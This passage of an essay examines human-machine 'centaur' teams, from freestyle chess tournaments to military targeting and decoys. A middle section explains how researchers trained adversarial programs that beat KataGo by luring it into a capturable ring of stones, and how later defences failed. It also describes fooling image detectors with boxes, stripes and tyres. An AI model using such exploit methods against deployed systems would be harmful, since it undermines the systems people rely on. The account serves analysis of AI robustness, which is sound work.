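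The final went better for the centaurs. In the first round Mission Control met Flyingfatman, a team led by the English IT specialist Nick Carlin, which steered the game into a sharp opening and then played a fairly new move that was not in the engine's opening book. Mission Control kept playing quickly when it needed to calculate for longer. At move 24 Carlin's team found a bishop move that prepared a sacrifice six moves later. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, estimates that the engine detected the sacrifice two or three moves too late to avoid it. It calculated for 11 minutes, made one more move and resigned. When Blauert tried the same opening against it in the seventh round, Mission Control chose a different 17th move and drew.

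Rajlich's team won the final with 6 points out of 9. Three others had 5½, and Mission Control came sixth with 4. Nickel wrote that centaurs had dominated, which is a little too strong. The five finalists he had marked as centaurs in the qualifier took 15 of the 25 points, or 60 percent, in their games against the other five. Two finalists partly changed roles for the final, but they finished on the same score, so swapping them between the groups still gives 60 percent. Under the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 70 rating points, roughly half of what Work's 70 percent implies. With only 25 games, luck could easily account for that lead.

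Dennis Breder, an international master who played as Klosterfrau and tied for second, was one of the two who changed roles. He took part in only two of his nine games and drew both. His engine played the other seven alone and scored 4½ points, though one of its wins came when Blauert ran out of time in a position that looked like a draw. Most of Breder's points came from an engine with a strong opening book, although a spectator reading the final table would have taken him for a successful centaur.

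The organisers planned a slower clock for the seventh tournament, 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, partly because they expected it to favour people. The winner was Anson Williams, who had led one of the teams that tied for second in the sixth. The eighth, in April 2008, returned to the faster clock. ChessBase reported that 55 percent of the games in its qualifier were draws, up from about 50 percent, and that the share of games lasting 30 moves or fewer had doubled to 20 percent. Cramton was among the ten who qualified, this time under a name of his own. He was clearly good at freestyle chess, and the 2005 win was no fluke, but by 2007 the ZackS account ranked 33rd in the freestyle ratings after 65 games. Even the team in Work's story could not dominate once others had learned the same skills and engines had improved.

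### Regan's comparison of the moves

One lost connection can decide a tournament, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the quality of the moves rather than the results. For the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he took 850 performances from the PAL/CSS series, each with at least 100 moves, and an almost equal number by engines playing alone in the same years. He used Stockfish 4 to analyze every position. That version was released after the games were played, which matters because his earlier version of the study used Rybka 3, a close relative of the engine that many of the freestyle teams had used.

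Regan ranked the performances mainly by how often players chose the move Stockfish rated best, and by their average error, meaning how much worse their moves were than the best ones in Stockfish's evaluation. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places on the first measure, when about 50 would be expected if the quality of play were equal. They took slightly fewer than expected on the second.

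The two results are compatible. A team that compares several engines will often choose the move most of them rank first, and a later engine will probably rank it first too. This produces many matches, but a few large errors can still raise the team's average error. The engines that beat the freestyle players on average error also had more time. Most of their best results came from test matches with two hours for the first 40 moves, whereas freestyle players had between 45 and 90 minutes for the whole game, plus increments.

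Regan's figures support the claim that freestyle games were among the best ever played up to 2008, but they don't show that the teams were more accurate than engines playing at a slower time control. The comparison includes every PAL/CSS entrant, many of which were engines without human help, so the freestyle figures partly reflect machines playing alone.

Regan's research is probably also part of the history of Work's claim, since Regan mentions that Cowen saw similar rankings while writing the book from which Work took the analogy. Such rankings could justify saying that teams played extremely well. The word "always" must have been added later, or at least Regan's data gave no basis for it.

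### What made a good centaur

If engines played better because of human judgment about chess, better chess players should have made better centaurs. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, using 112 players who had entered both ordinary tournaments and tournaments with machines. They collected the data in 2017 and compared three kinds of chess. In ordinary games, people played alone. In centaur games, they could consult an engine at any time. In engine games, the program chose every move, but a person had selected it, adjusted its settings and built its opening book.

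In ordinary games, a player rated 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, a higher rating had no effect on the chance of winning and made losing only very slightly less likely. The engine's rating made no detectable difference either, presumably because everyone could get a program close to the best.

A player's earlier record in centaur games did predict success. An increase of one standard deviation in that record raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points. Past results are bound to predict future results to some extent, so Krakowski and colleagues also tried a measure that did not depend on winning, the number of different engines a player had used. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. The winners' backgrounds were consistent with this. Of the 12 tournament winners whose careers the researchers could trace,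 ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, and those six averaged 1994, below the 2000 that the US federation requires of an "expert".

This supports Kasparov's view that process matters more than playing strength. It doesn't show that someone who knows no chess could fill the human role, because the players in the sample had an average rating above 1800 and were all familiar with the game. It also compares centaurs only with other centaurs, so the data would not distinguish a player who improved the engine's moves from one who built up a good record by leaving the engine alone while others interfered with theirs.

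The study also shows that machines made results more even. Draws made up 39 percent of the ordinary games, 54 percent of the centaur games and 77 percent of the engine games. In engine games, experience at selecting and adjusting programs still seemed to prevent some losses, though that finding rests on only 122 games and did not hold up in a smaller subset. If the finding is right, people still contributed after engines took over the moves, but they did so in the days before the game, as Jagannathan had.

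### How engines caught up

The amateurs of 2005 and Carlin's team in 2007 could look beyond the limit of an engine's search. Faster processors and better search extended that limit every year. The other human advantage, a sense of which positions are good in the long term, lasted longer because engines judged positions by rules and values that people had written into them.

AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, acquired that judgment without human instruction. It started with only the rules, played against itself and adjusted a neural network according to the results. In tests published in 2018, it beat Stockfish, then among the strongest engines in the world. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principle, followed within months and won the engine championship in 2019. Stockfish regained the title in 2020 after adding a neural network. Leela and Stockfish are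 both free, so anyone with an ordinary computer could have much of the new judgment almost at once.

*The 2022 World Computer Chess Championships* reports that the best program was rated about 1600 at the first computer tournament in 1970 and almost 3600 in 2022. The organisers think that a strong grandmaster last beat a top program in a serious game in 2005, the year of the first PAL/CSS tournament. The best human players are rated below 2900. The human and computer rating scales are only roughly comparable, but if they matched, a human rated 700 points below a program would score less than two points in 100 games.

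At the 2022 event, three programs dominated the three championships and drew every game they played against each other. Each championship ended in a tie for first place. The organisers had to settle two of the ties with a short game in which White gets more time but a draw counts as a win for Black.

Correspondence chess has followed the same pattern. It is the closest thing to freestyle chess that people still play seriously, because the international federation allows engines and players have ample time to analyze. But games between the leading players now mostly end in draws, so it is very hard to show that human analysis adds more than a few extra hours of computing would.

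But a draw is weak evidence that the person contributes nothing. If chess is a draw with good play on both sides, a slightly better player can't beat a good one. Human help could therefore still improve some of the moves, though it now rarely changes the result.

### When an override helps

A team need never play worse than its engine would on the same hardware with the same time, because the human can enter every move the engine recommends. The claim that humans have become a handicap in chess can therefore only apply to those who sometimes reject the recommended move. Whether a team plays better or worse than its engine depends on these overrides.

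The following numbers are invented, but they show how quickly a partner of constant skill can become a handicap as the engine improves. Suppose the engine errs on a share e of its moves. The person corrects 60 percent of the errors and wrongly overrules 2 percent of the good moves. Then the share of overrides that help is

0.6e / (0.6e + 0.02(1 − e)).

For every 10,000 moves, this gives:

| Engine's error rate (e) | Errors corrected | Good moves spoiled | Share of overrides that help |
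|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 180 | 77% |
| 5% | 300 | 190 | 61% |
| 1% | 60 | 198 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 200 | 3% |

If each correction gains as much as each spoiled move loses, overriding the engine does more harm than good when its error rate, e, falls below about 3.2 percent. To break even with the best engine in the table, the person would have to spoil no more than about 6 good moves in 10,000 instead of 200.

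Gains and losses are rarely equal in practice. Many positions offer two or three moves of almost the same value, so a person who picks the second best loses almost nothing, but catching a blunder can save the game. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the invented partner would still come out ahead if the average correction gained more than about 33 times what the average spoiled move lost.

Some engine errors are not worth correcting. In one of the 2022 championships, the engine Ginkgo astonished its programmer by missing a checkmate in one move that a beginner might have spotted. It played a pawn move instead and still won, because its position was already overwhelming. To improve on a modern engine, a person has to find the rare mistakes that change the result and leave nearly everything else alone.

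### Simulated centaurs

Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulated teams to test whether anyone could do that. Maia, a neural network trained on human games to play like a person rated about 1900, which is strong but below master level, stood in for the human. The machine partner was a version of Leela. When the two picked different moves, a "manager" chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, playing each of 500 openings once with each colour.

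In the first experiment Maia and Leela were about equally strong. Alone, Maia scored 40 points per 100 games against Stockfish and Leela 35. Choosing between them at random gave a result in between, so mixing two styles did not help by itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein then compared three better managers:

- An expert, itself a strong chess engine, evaluated the two suggested moves and chose the one it liked more. The team scored 48. Deeper search raised this only to about 50, even though the expert playing by itself at its deepest setting would have scored 94.
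- A trained manager saw only the position, not the suggested moves, and had learned from the results of earlier games which partner tended to do better in such positions. It scored 54.
- An "oracle" played out both suggestions to the end of the game, using an exact copy of the opponent, and chose the one with the better result. It scored 80.

The expert's result was disappointing because it chose moves that would have been best if it could have played the rest of the game itself. Maia and Leela had to play the later moves, and they did not always follow the expert's plan. The trained manager had much less knowledge of chess but more knowledge of its two partners. This fits what Krakowski and colleagues found in real centaurs, and what Stephen said about his 10,000 practice games.

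Some knowledge of chess still seems necessary. Shoresh and Loewenstein found that the trained manager's network gave more weight to pieces under attack than to others, although nobody had taught it how the pieces move. They advise human operators not to neglect their own knowledge of the field, even when the machine has more expertise.

The other experiments paired an unchanged Maia with three stronger versions of Leela, against a stronger Stockfish each time. The expert and the trained manager still improved on Leela alone at the smallest gap in strength, but neither did at the two larger gaps. The oracle improved on even the strongest Leela by following Maia's advice only occasionally. A weak partner can therefore still help a much stronger one, but only in a few decisive positions, and the managers without knowledge of the future could not identify them.

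In the early 1980s, people could have used a rule to decide when to trust a human over a machine, because Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko had shown that machines were better at tactics and people at positional play, especially with pawn structures. Kosyrev's blocked bishop in 2005 fit this pattern. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for a similar rule in the trained manager's choices. They measured 15 features, such as the number of pawn groups and the freedom of the king, but no single feature did much to distinguish the positions in which the manager favored Maia from those in which it favored Leela. A combination of features worked, but it was too complicated to put into words, so a coach could not have taught it to a new operator as a rule of thumb.

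No people took part in the experiment, and Maia and Leela both chose moves without searching ahead, so even the strongest Leela was far weaker than a full engine. A real centaur can also do more than pick one of two moves, as Cramton and Stephen did when they explored a line with their engines. That the simulated managers failed at large gaps therefore doesn't prove that a skilled team would. But the gap between a 1900 player and a modern engine is much larger than any in the experiment, and no human partner has an oracle.

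Computers have also taken over the human's job of choosing between programs. In February 2024, Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* pointed out that freestyle players had often contributed by deciding which program to trust when several disagreed. Cowen writes the blog with a fellow economist, so the correction came from the same source as Work's analogy. According to the post, this strategy stopped making sense years earlier, when engines became too strong, but differences between modern engines had made the choice worthwhile again, this time with a program choosing. Tom Zahavy and his colleagues had combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero, each trained to play differently, in a system that switched to another approach when one got stuck. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on puzzles designed to defeat chess computers.

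That is quite close to what the amateurs did with Shredder and Fritz in 2005. Their idea of comparing several engines is still in use, but people are no longer needed to do the comparing.

### When the lead ended

Dating the change exactly would require a yearly match between a strong team and the same engine on the same hardware, and nobody seems to have run that experiment. The tournament results allow only a rough estimate. In 2005 good teams were clearly ahead. In the summer of 2006 they still kept the engines out of the final, but only with a time control chosen to help them. By June 2007 they had no visible advantage in the qualifier and a small one in the final. After 2008 the evidence becomes indirect. In data that ran to 2017, differences in human skill still affected how well centaurs did, but draws were becoming more common, and after AlphaZero even the human advantage in long-term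 judgment was in doubt.

Gwern put the length of the centaur era at ten years and Amodei put it at 20, but the estimates can be reconciled if they apply to different kinds of chess. Counted from Kasparov's 1998 match in León, Gwern's era ends in 2008 with the last PAL/CSS tournament, and Amodei's ends in 2018 with AlphaZero. The earlier date is about right for games of an hour or so, in which the person has a minute or less for most moves. The later date is more plausible for correspondence chess, where players had time to check an idea before trusting it.

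People still prepare openings, choose programs and fix faults between games, and a person who knows when not to overrule the engine does not weaken its play. But the contribution that Work described, in which the machine presents the possibilities and the person chooses among them better than the machine would, has largely gone.

When Work gave his speeches in 2015, the teams' lead in games played at the speed of the 2005 tournament had therefore probably been small or absent for several years. In the Army War College speech that introduced the chess analogy, he warned that "Battlefield advantages in the future are going to be very short-lived", according to *Work Details the Future of War at Army Defense College*, because so much technology was already available to everyone. Widely available technology also ended the lead of the best freestyle teams, since their opponents did not have to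 learn their methods once they could download a better engine.

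## Hidden information, deception and unwritten rules

Human partners stopped improving the play of chess engines, but in chess both players see the whole board, follow the same rules and agree on who has won. People who expect war to turn out differently often point to the "fog of war". The phrase can mean that a commander doesn't know where the enemy is, that the enemy is trying to mislead, or that nobody has a full list of what either side may do and what counts as winning. Machines now perform well when positions are hidden, but much less well against opponents who study their weaknesses. Self-play, the training method behind many of their victories, requires written rules.

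### Why hidden information changes how to play

In chess, a player with the best move loses nothing if the opponent sees it coming. Under imperfect information, being predictable can be fatal. Suppose a supply convoy can take a short road or a long one, and the enemy can ambush only one of them. The convoy delivers three loads a day by the short road, one by the long road, and none if it meets the ambush. If it always takes the short road, the enemy will soon be waiting there every day. If it takes the short road with probability p, its average delivery is

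1 − p loads when the ambush is on the short road, and 3p loads when the ambush is on the long road.

An enemy who knows p will wait wherever the convoy's average is lower, so the convoy does best when the two averages are equal. That happens at p = 1/4, which guarantees an average of three quarters of a load a day wherever the enemy waits. The convoy should take the better road only one day in four, and pick the days at random. Game theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy. When neither side can gain by changing its own plan alone, the two plans form a Nash equilibrium.

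The value of the short road on a given day therefore depends on how often the convoy takes it on other days. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) say in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that this kind of dependence is why such games have been hard for AI.

A player must also use the opponent's moves to infer hidden information. In the board game Stratego, each side arranges 40 pieces in secret. Suppose the opponent advances an unidentified piece that was equally likely to be strong or weak. The piece is certainly strong if the opponent only advances strong pieces, but the chance drops to two thirds if the opponent advances weak pieces half as often as strong ones. How much a move reveals therefore depends on how often the opponent bluffs, and how often bluffing works depends on what the other player will believe.

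### Machine results in games with hidden information

Poker programs beat professionals in two-player games in 2017 and in games with several players in 2019. But poker involves rather little hidden information. A Texas hold'em player has one of 1,326 possible hands, and the two-player programs could hold in memory every deal either side might have to consider, at most about 1.6 million.

Fog of War chess hides far more. The pieces move as in ordinary chess, but players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. They get no warning of check, and they win by capturing the king. What a player has seen often fits a million possible positions, and sometimes a billion. The poker methods would have to work through a set of as many as 10^18 positions.

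*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes a program called Obscuro that avoids that calculation. Obscuro keeps a list of all the positions that are still possible, usually no more than a million, and draws a few hundred of them at random each turn. From these it builds a tree of moves and replies, computes a strategy close to equilibrium for both sides, extends the tree where that strategy leads, and repeats until time runs out. An ordinary chess engine, Stockfish, scores the positions at the ends of the branches. Obscuro ignores long chains of "I know that you know that I know", a shortcut that can fail in theory but works well in practice.

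Obscuro scored 97–3 against players of mixed strength. Zhang and Sandholm left out 17 other games because of lost connections, opponents who lost on purpose and similar problems. Obscuro then beat the top-ranked human 16–4 over two days, and the human had the night in between to study the first ten games. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds a move. This is the usual pace for Fog of War chess, but the results don't show how a person would do with an hour to think.

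The program also randomises less than the convoy example might suggest. It chooses randomly among at most three moves, and only when it calculates that doing so is safe. With these limits, it scored 70 percent against a version of itself that randomised more freely.

Computers took longer to master Stratego, whose pieces can start in more than 10^33 arrangements. An industrial research effort costing millions of dollars had produced a program that was still weaker than the best humans. Sokota and colleagues trained their program, Ataraxos, for a few thousand dollars. One of its networks learned to choose moves by playing against itself, and another learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. During a match, Ataraxos uses the second network to generate likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out candidate moves in each, and becomes more likely to choose the moves that turn out well.

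Ataraxos played a 20-game test match against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships. The match lasted three weeks so that he could prepare between games. He knew the program would not adapt to him, and he earned extra money for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played 40 games against it and won two.

Taking turns doesn't seem to be essential either. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that plays an online strategy game combining hidden information with real-time play. The program beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, and came first in every weekly ranking during a two-month run on the public server.

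These margins are smaller than in chess. Ataraxos's 85 percent corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points, while the best chess engines lead the best humans by roughly 700. Luck explains part of the difference, because the weaker player wins more often in a game that requires taking risks. None of the matches included a human-machine team, so a human partner might still have helped the program. But a person who wins 18 games out of 50 against a program may not know which of its moves to reject.

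Not being able to see the enemy is therefore a poor reason to expect people to keep an advantage over machines. Hidden information makes the calculation larger and changes its form, but in these games machines now do that calculation better than the best human players.

A good match record can also hide a weakness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares digital card game programs that were closely matched when they played each other. Against a learner trained specifically to exploit them, their results were 28 points apart, though the size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison uses one training run per program. Niemeijer had 20 games to find a flaw in Ataraxos, far fewer than a machine could play while looking for one.

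### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, both players can see the whole board, so nothing is hidden. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues nevertheless trained a program that beat KataGo almost every time, although human amateurs can beat that program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, whereas a program in self-play learns from both sides of its games. When the attacking program looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. Wang and colleagues could run the network on any position, but they did not use its internal settings.

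Their first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked mainly when KataGo did not look ahead, and a simple rule about passing stopped it completely. They then trained another attacker against the repaired program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. At a setting where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97 percent of 1,000 games. When KataGo searched so deeply that a single move would take more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 36 of 50 games.

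For most of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent. That estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, so an operator who relied on it would have had no useful warning.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. He was one level below the top amateur ranking, according to the Financial Times. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he beat a KataGo system in 14 of 15 games with no computer help during play. He also won after giving a KataGo bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically anyone.

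Without further training, the attacking program won only 6 percent of its games against Leela Zero and less than 4 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. People did better with the ring, which Pelrine also used to beat Leela Zero and others have used against several more programs. A person who understands why the trick works can probably adjust it to a new opponent, whereas the attacking program still chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies.

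### How well the defences held

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings, and the program soon stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against this defence and two others. One of the other two alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the old design caused the weakness.

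The table combines their results with one from the project's summary, *Beyond the Board*. More search steps mean the defending program computes for longer.

| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by a new ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program, thinking longer | 65,536 | 27% |
| Extra training positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
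| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each of the defences helped somewhat. Against the program that had been through nine rounds, one fresh attacker won 81 percent of games at 512 search steps but only 4 percent at 4,096. Finding new attacks during those rounds also took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. But the defender has to stop every version of the trick, because an attacker needs only one that works. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack took little computing, but they could not make the program safe from an attack that changed.

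The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays an equal that reasons the same way may never have to learn to judge a ring correctly. Human players learn this easily. They found the differences between the successive attacks subtle, and those differences did not make the danger harder for them to spot.

This is the best case so far for pairing a human with a much stronger machine. A modest player who accepted nearly all of KataGo's moves and intervened only when a ring was forming could probably have saved many of the lost games. Neither group of researchers tested such a team, so how much it would help is unknown.

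### Decoys and disguise in war

Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a similar failure in a test of Squad X, a DARPA programme that was developing a system to detect approaching people. According to Futurism, eight Marines helped train the system for six days, and then the engineers challenged them to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) reports that two somersaulted for 300 metres, two walked under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and moved along disguised as it. Phil Root of DARPA remembered hearing the pair in the box giggling all the way.

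This is distribution shift that an opponent causes on purpose. The system had learned what walking people look like, so the Marines avoided looking like that. They had also watched the system work for most of a week, which gave them something close to the access that Wang and colleagues had to KataGo. A sentry would presumably have noticed people giggling inside a box, though the published accounts mention no human guard for comparison. The test is several years old, and image systems trained on more varied pictures may do better.

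Russia has tried the same thing in Ukraine. In 2023 satellite pictures showed bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres give many computer vision models "difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (The Defense Post, 2024). The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* took her remarks as confirmation of the purpose. Her remarks don't show how many missiles missed because of the tyres.

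By June 2026 Russian lorries on supply roads had black and white stripes, apparently to confuse drones that identify targets by image. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, the aerospace engineer Todd Humphreys says that a person can easily recognise a striped lorry. The software would need retraining on thousands of pictures of them, and the Russians could then change the pattern. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology programme, replied that Ukraine was adapting continuously. Work's warning about "algorithms based on old data" fits this contest fairly well.

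People are not hard to deceive either. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles* relays a Washington Post report that the copies could look real to the cameras of Russian drones, which passed the locations to ships in the Black Sea. An unnamed Ukrainian official claimed that the copies had drawn at least ten cruise missiles within a few weeks. People presumably looked at the video and ordered the strikes. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* reports that two years later the commander of Ukraine's air force said Russian missiles had also hit mock Patriot air defence systems and mock aircraft. Both claims come from the side that built the decoys.

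In War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, a soldier describes a smaller deception near Pokrovsk in January 2025. He did not know who held a trench there. The Russians were listening to his unit's radio, so he pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, his unit watched through a drone's thermal camera as two soldiers came out of a bunker to search it, along with an unarmed third person who appeared to be a prisoner. This revealed that the Russians held the position. The writer, who now runs a company that makes decoys, says he is proposing how such tricks would affect automated systems and has not observed it.

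### What deceives people and what deceives machines

Some tricks fool either people or software, but not both. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) points out that stripes may hide a lorry from image software, but they make it more conspicuous to a human drone pilot and do nothing against a thermal camera. Navies first used such paint in the First World War, hoping submarine crews would misjudge a ship's course. British figures show that submarines attacked painted ships slightly more often than plain ones, but of the ships that torpedoes hit, 43 percent of the painted ones sank, compared with 54 percent of the others.

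| Trick | Effect on people | Effect on machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of stones in Go | Even amateurs can see the danger | Beat several of the strongest programs |
| Cardboard box and fir tree | No published comparison | Defeated the detection system |
| Striped lorries | More conspicuous | Plausible, but no published test |
| Wooden rocket launchers | Apparently drew at least ten missiles | No published comparison |
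| Fake radio call | Drew soldiers into the open | No published comparison |

The evidence is patchy, and no case in the table compares a person and a machine facing the same military trick under controlled conditions. It suggests that the tricks that beat machines exploit gaps in what they learned and often look absurd to a person, while those that beat people supply a believable story, such as a dummy rocket launcher parked where a real one might be. There is no obvious reason why a believable copy should fool a machine any less, because an accurate copy has the features the software learned to look for.

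Deceivers can also try to fool both the software and the human operator. TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* describes Chinese manufacturers who advertise inflatable aircraft and vehicles with imitation heat and radar signatures. If these work as advertised, adding a thermal camera will help less than it does against stripes. Late in 2026 Russian troops were putting uniformed mannequins beside mock machine guns on pickup trucks, probably to distract drones with machine vision. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* says there is no reliable data on whether this works. A mannequin that fools the software may also fool a tired operator with a small screen.

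### What self-play needs

Machines might learn to resist such tricks by practising against them, as KataGo partly did. Self-play needs a simulator to work out what follows from each move, a score to record who won, and an enormous number of repetitions. The simulator that Straka and colleagues built can produce more than 40 million frames of their game a second on one graphics processor. They trained the program for a week on four processors, and the only feedback it received from each game was whether it had won.

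A simulator also records what was hidden, so guesses can be checked afterwards. The network that guesses hidden pieces for Ataraxos learned by comparing its guesses with the real pieces. An army often never learns what was really there. The Kyiv Independent's summary of the *Washington Post* story on decoys suggests that destroyed wooden copies may partly explain Russia's boasts about the launchers it had hit. A targeting system trained on those claims would have learned to count hits on wooden decoys as successes.

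Sokota and colleagues limit their conclusion to strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed", and expect practical AI for many of them. Fog of War chess meets this condition even though players may see little of the enemy, because its rules guarantee that they always know which moves are legal. Obscuro relies on complete rules like these to list the possible positions.

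A military simulator contains only the actions that its designers put in. For the Marines' test, someone would have had to think of a cardboard box, decide that soldiers could walk under it, and model what a camera would see. Designers can vary paint, weather and equipment at random, which should help with the kinds of changes they anticipated. But KataGo's defenders knew exactly which trick they faced, in a game with fully specified rules, and their program still lost to new versions of the trick after nine rounds of practice.

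An enemy can also change the rules by taking options away, for example by destroying a bridge or jamming a radio. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports experiments on programs trained by self-play in small games, most of them simplified poker, in which an adversary could remove some of the player's legal moves. Removing well-chosen moves did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a game with 5,531. The programs did not recover with longer training. These games are too small for the figures to predict how a military system would perform, but the programs had trouble even though each game kept its aim and most of its rules.

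War also lacks a simple winning condition like capturing the flag in Stratego. To train a machine for a campaign, someone must decide in advance how many destroyed launchers are worth a damaged port or an offended ally, and express that in numbers. Goldfarb and Lindsay call this judgment and expect it to stay with people. If the government changes its aims during the war, the machine will have been trained for the old ones.

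Self-play may still be useful for narrower jobs. A simulator can come much closer to reality when physics determines most of what happens, as in intercepting a missile. But the enemy still chooses the decoys, which was part of Parnas's objection to the missile shield of the 1980s. People also train in exercises with artificial rules, but they bring experience from outside the exercise. A sentry who has never trained against a moving box still knows that boxes don't move by themselves.

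### When overrides pay again

An enemy who makes the machine less accurate can make a human partner useful again. The invented partner in the chess calculation corrected 60 percent of the engine's errors and wrongly overruled 2 percent of its good moves. Suppose the same person oversees a targeting system that makes 10,000 decisions and normally gets 1 percent of them wrong. The enemy then changes its methods, and the error rate rises to 20 percent. The figures in the table are also invented.

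| Situation | Machine's errors | Errors corrected | Good decisions spoiled | Net effect of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 100 | 60 | 198 | −138 |
| A disguise that the person sees through | 2,000 | 1,200 | 160 | +1,040 |
| A decoy that also fools the person, who corrects only 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 160 | −60 |
| The person grows suspicious and overrules 20% of good decisions | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,600 | −400 |

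The human partner who was a handicap in ordinary conditions becomes very valuable against a disguise like the ring in Go, but is slightly worse than having no partner against a decoy as convincing as the wooden launchers. Because the machine is wrong so often, though, a person who spoils 2 percent of its good decisions needs to correct only 8 percent of its errors to break even.

The danger in the last row is easy to miss. Once officers know that some launchers are made of wood, they may doubt real ones. Carlsen did something similar when he passed up a promising attack because he suspected computer preparation. A few decoys can therefore help an enemy in two ways, by attracting missiles and by making officers afraid to hit real targets.

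A person does best by leaving the machine alone in ordinary conditions and stepping in when conditions change, which requires noticing the change. A Go player can see a ring forming on the board, but a targeting officer may learn of a new paint scheme only after several convoys have got through. Waiting for the machine to report a problem is risky, since KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 99 percent in lost positions.

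The person may be needed only until engineers retrain the software, as Humphreys's description of the striped lorries implies. If the enemy then changes the pattern, the person is needed again. Another machine could sometimes take the person's place. Stripes do not mislead a thermal camera, and the program that beat KataGo won few games against Leela Zero, so comparing two programs might have exposed many of the attacks. The amateurs of 2005 also compared programs, but software could do this without a person. The method fails when the programs share a weakness, as Pelrine showed by beating both KataGo and Leela Zero.

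What a person gets to see matters as much as how perceptive they are. An officer who must approve each strike has a chance to refuse one on a decoy, but a disguise can make the software miss a real target. Operators of the Hornet, an American drone that Ukraine uses against supply lorries, select a target that the software may have flagged, and Brave1's spokesman says a human authorises every strike. That approval doesn't help if stripes keep a lorry from being flagged, even if a human would easily recognise it. To catch such misses, somebody has to watch video in which the software has found nothing.

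## Decisions with little time

Checking a machine takes time, whether by watching video for what the software has missed or in some other way. In 2005 Cramton and Stephen usually had enough time to check their machines. The time available varies far more in war than in chess, from seconds in missile defence to weeks in campaign planning, so a human partner may help with some decisions but not others.

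### The chess clock and the missile

The 2005 clock of 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move also applied in the semi-finals and the final, according to ChessBase's schedule. In a 40-move game, it comes to

(60 × 60 + 40 × 15) / 40 = 105 seconds a move.

At the Reagan forum, Work talked about missiles "screaming in at you at Mach 6" (Pellerin, 2015). At sea level that is about 2,040 metres a second, so the missile covers 100 kilometres in about 49 seconds, less than half the time the amateurs had for an average move. If the defenders have to launch an interceptor at least 20 seconds before impact, they have 29 seconds to recognise the missile and decide. A slower cruise missile, flying at 250 metres a second, would take nearly seven minutes to cover the same distance, enough time for almost four average chess moves.

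The table compares these times with other chess clocks, again for games of 40 moves.

| Situation | Time available |
|---|---|
| Blitz tie-break under the 2005 rules (5 minutes + 1 second) | 8.5 seconds a move |
| First tie-break under the 2005 rules (15 minutes + 5 seconds) | 27.5 seconds a move |
| Mach 6 missile first seen 100 km away | 49 seconds |
| Patriot crew facing an apparent missile, March 2003 | About a minute |
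| Second freestyle tournament, 2006 (45 minutes + 5 seconds) | 72.5 seconds a move |
| First freestyle tournament, 2005 (60 minutes + 15 seconds) | 105 seconds a move |
| Seventh freestyle tournament (90 minutes + 30 seconds) | 165 seconds a move |
| Correspondence chess (50 days for ten moves) | 5 days a move |

The averages understate the difference because a chess player can move quickly in easy positions and save the time for hard ones, as the amateurs did in the decisive game of the 2005 final. A missile crew can't save time from quiet periods to use during an attack.

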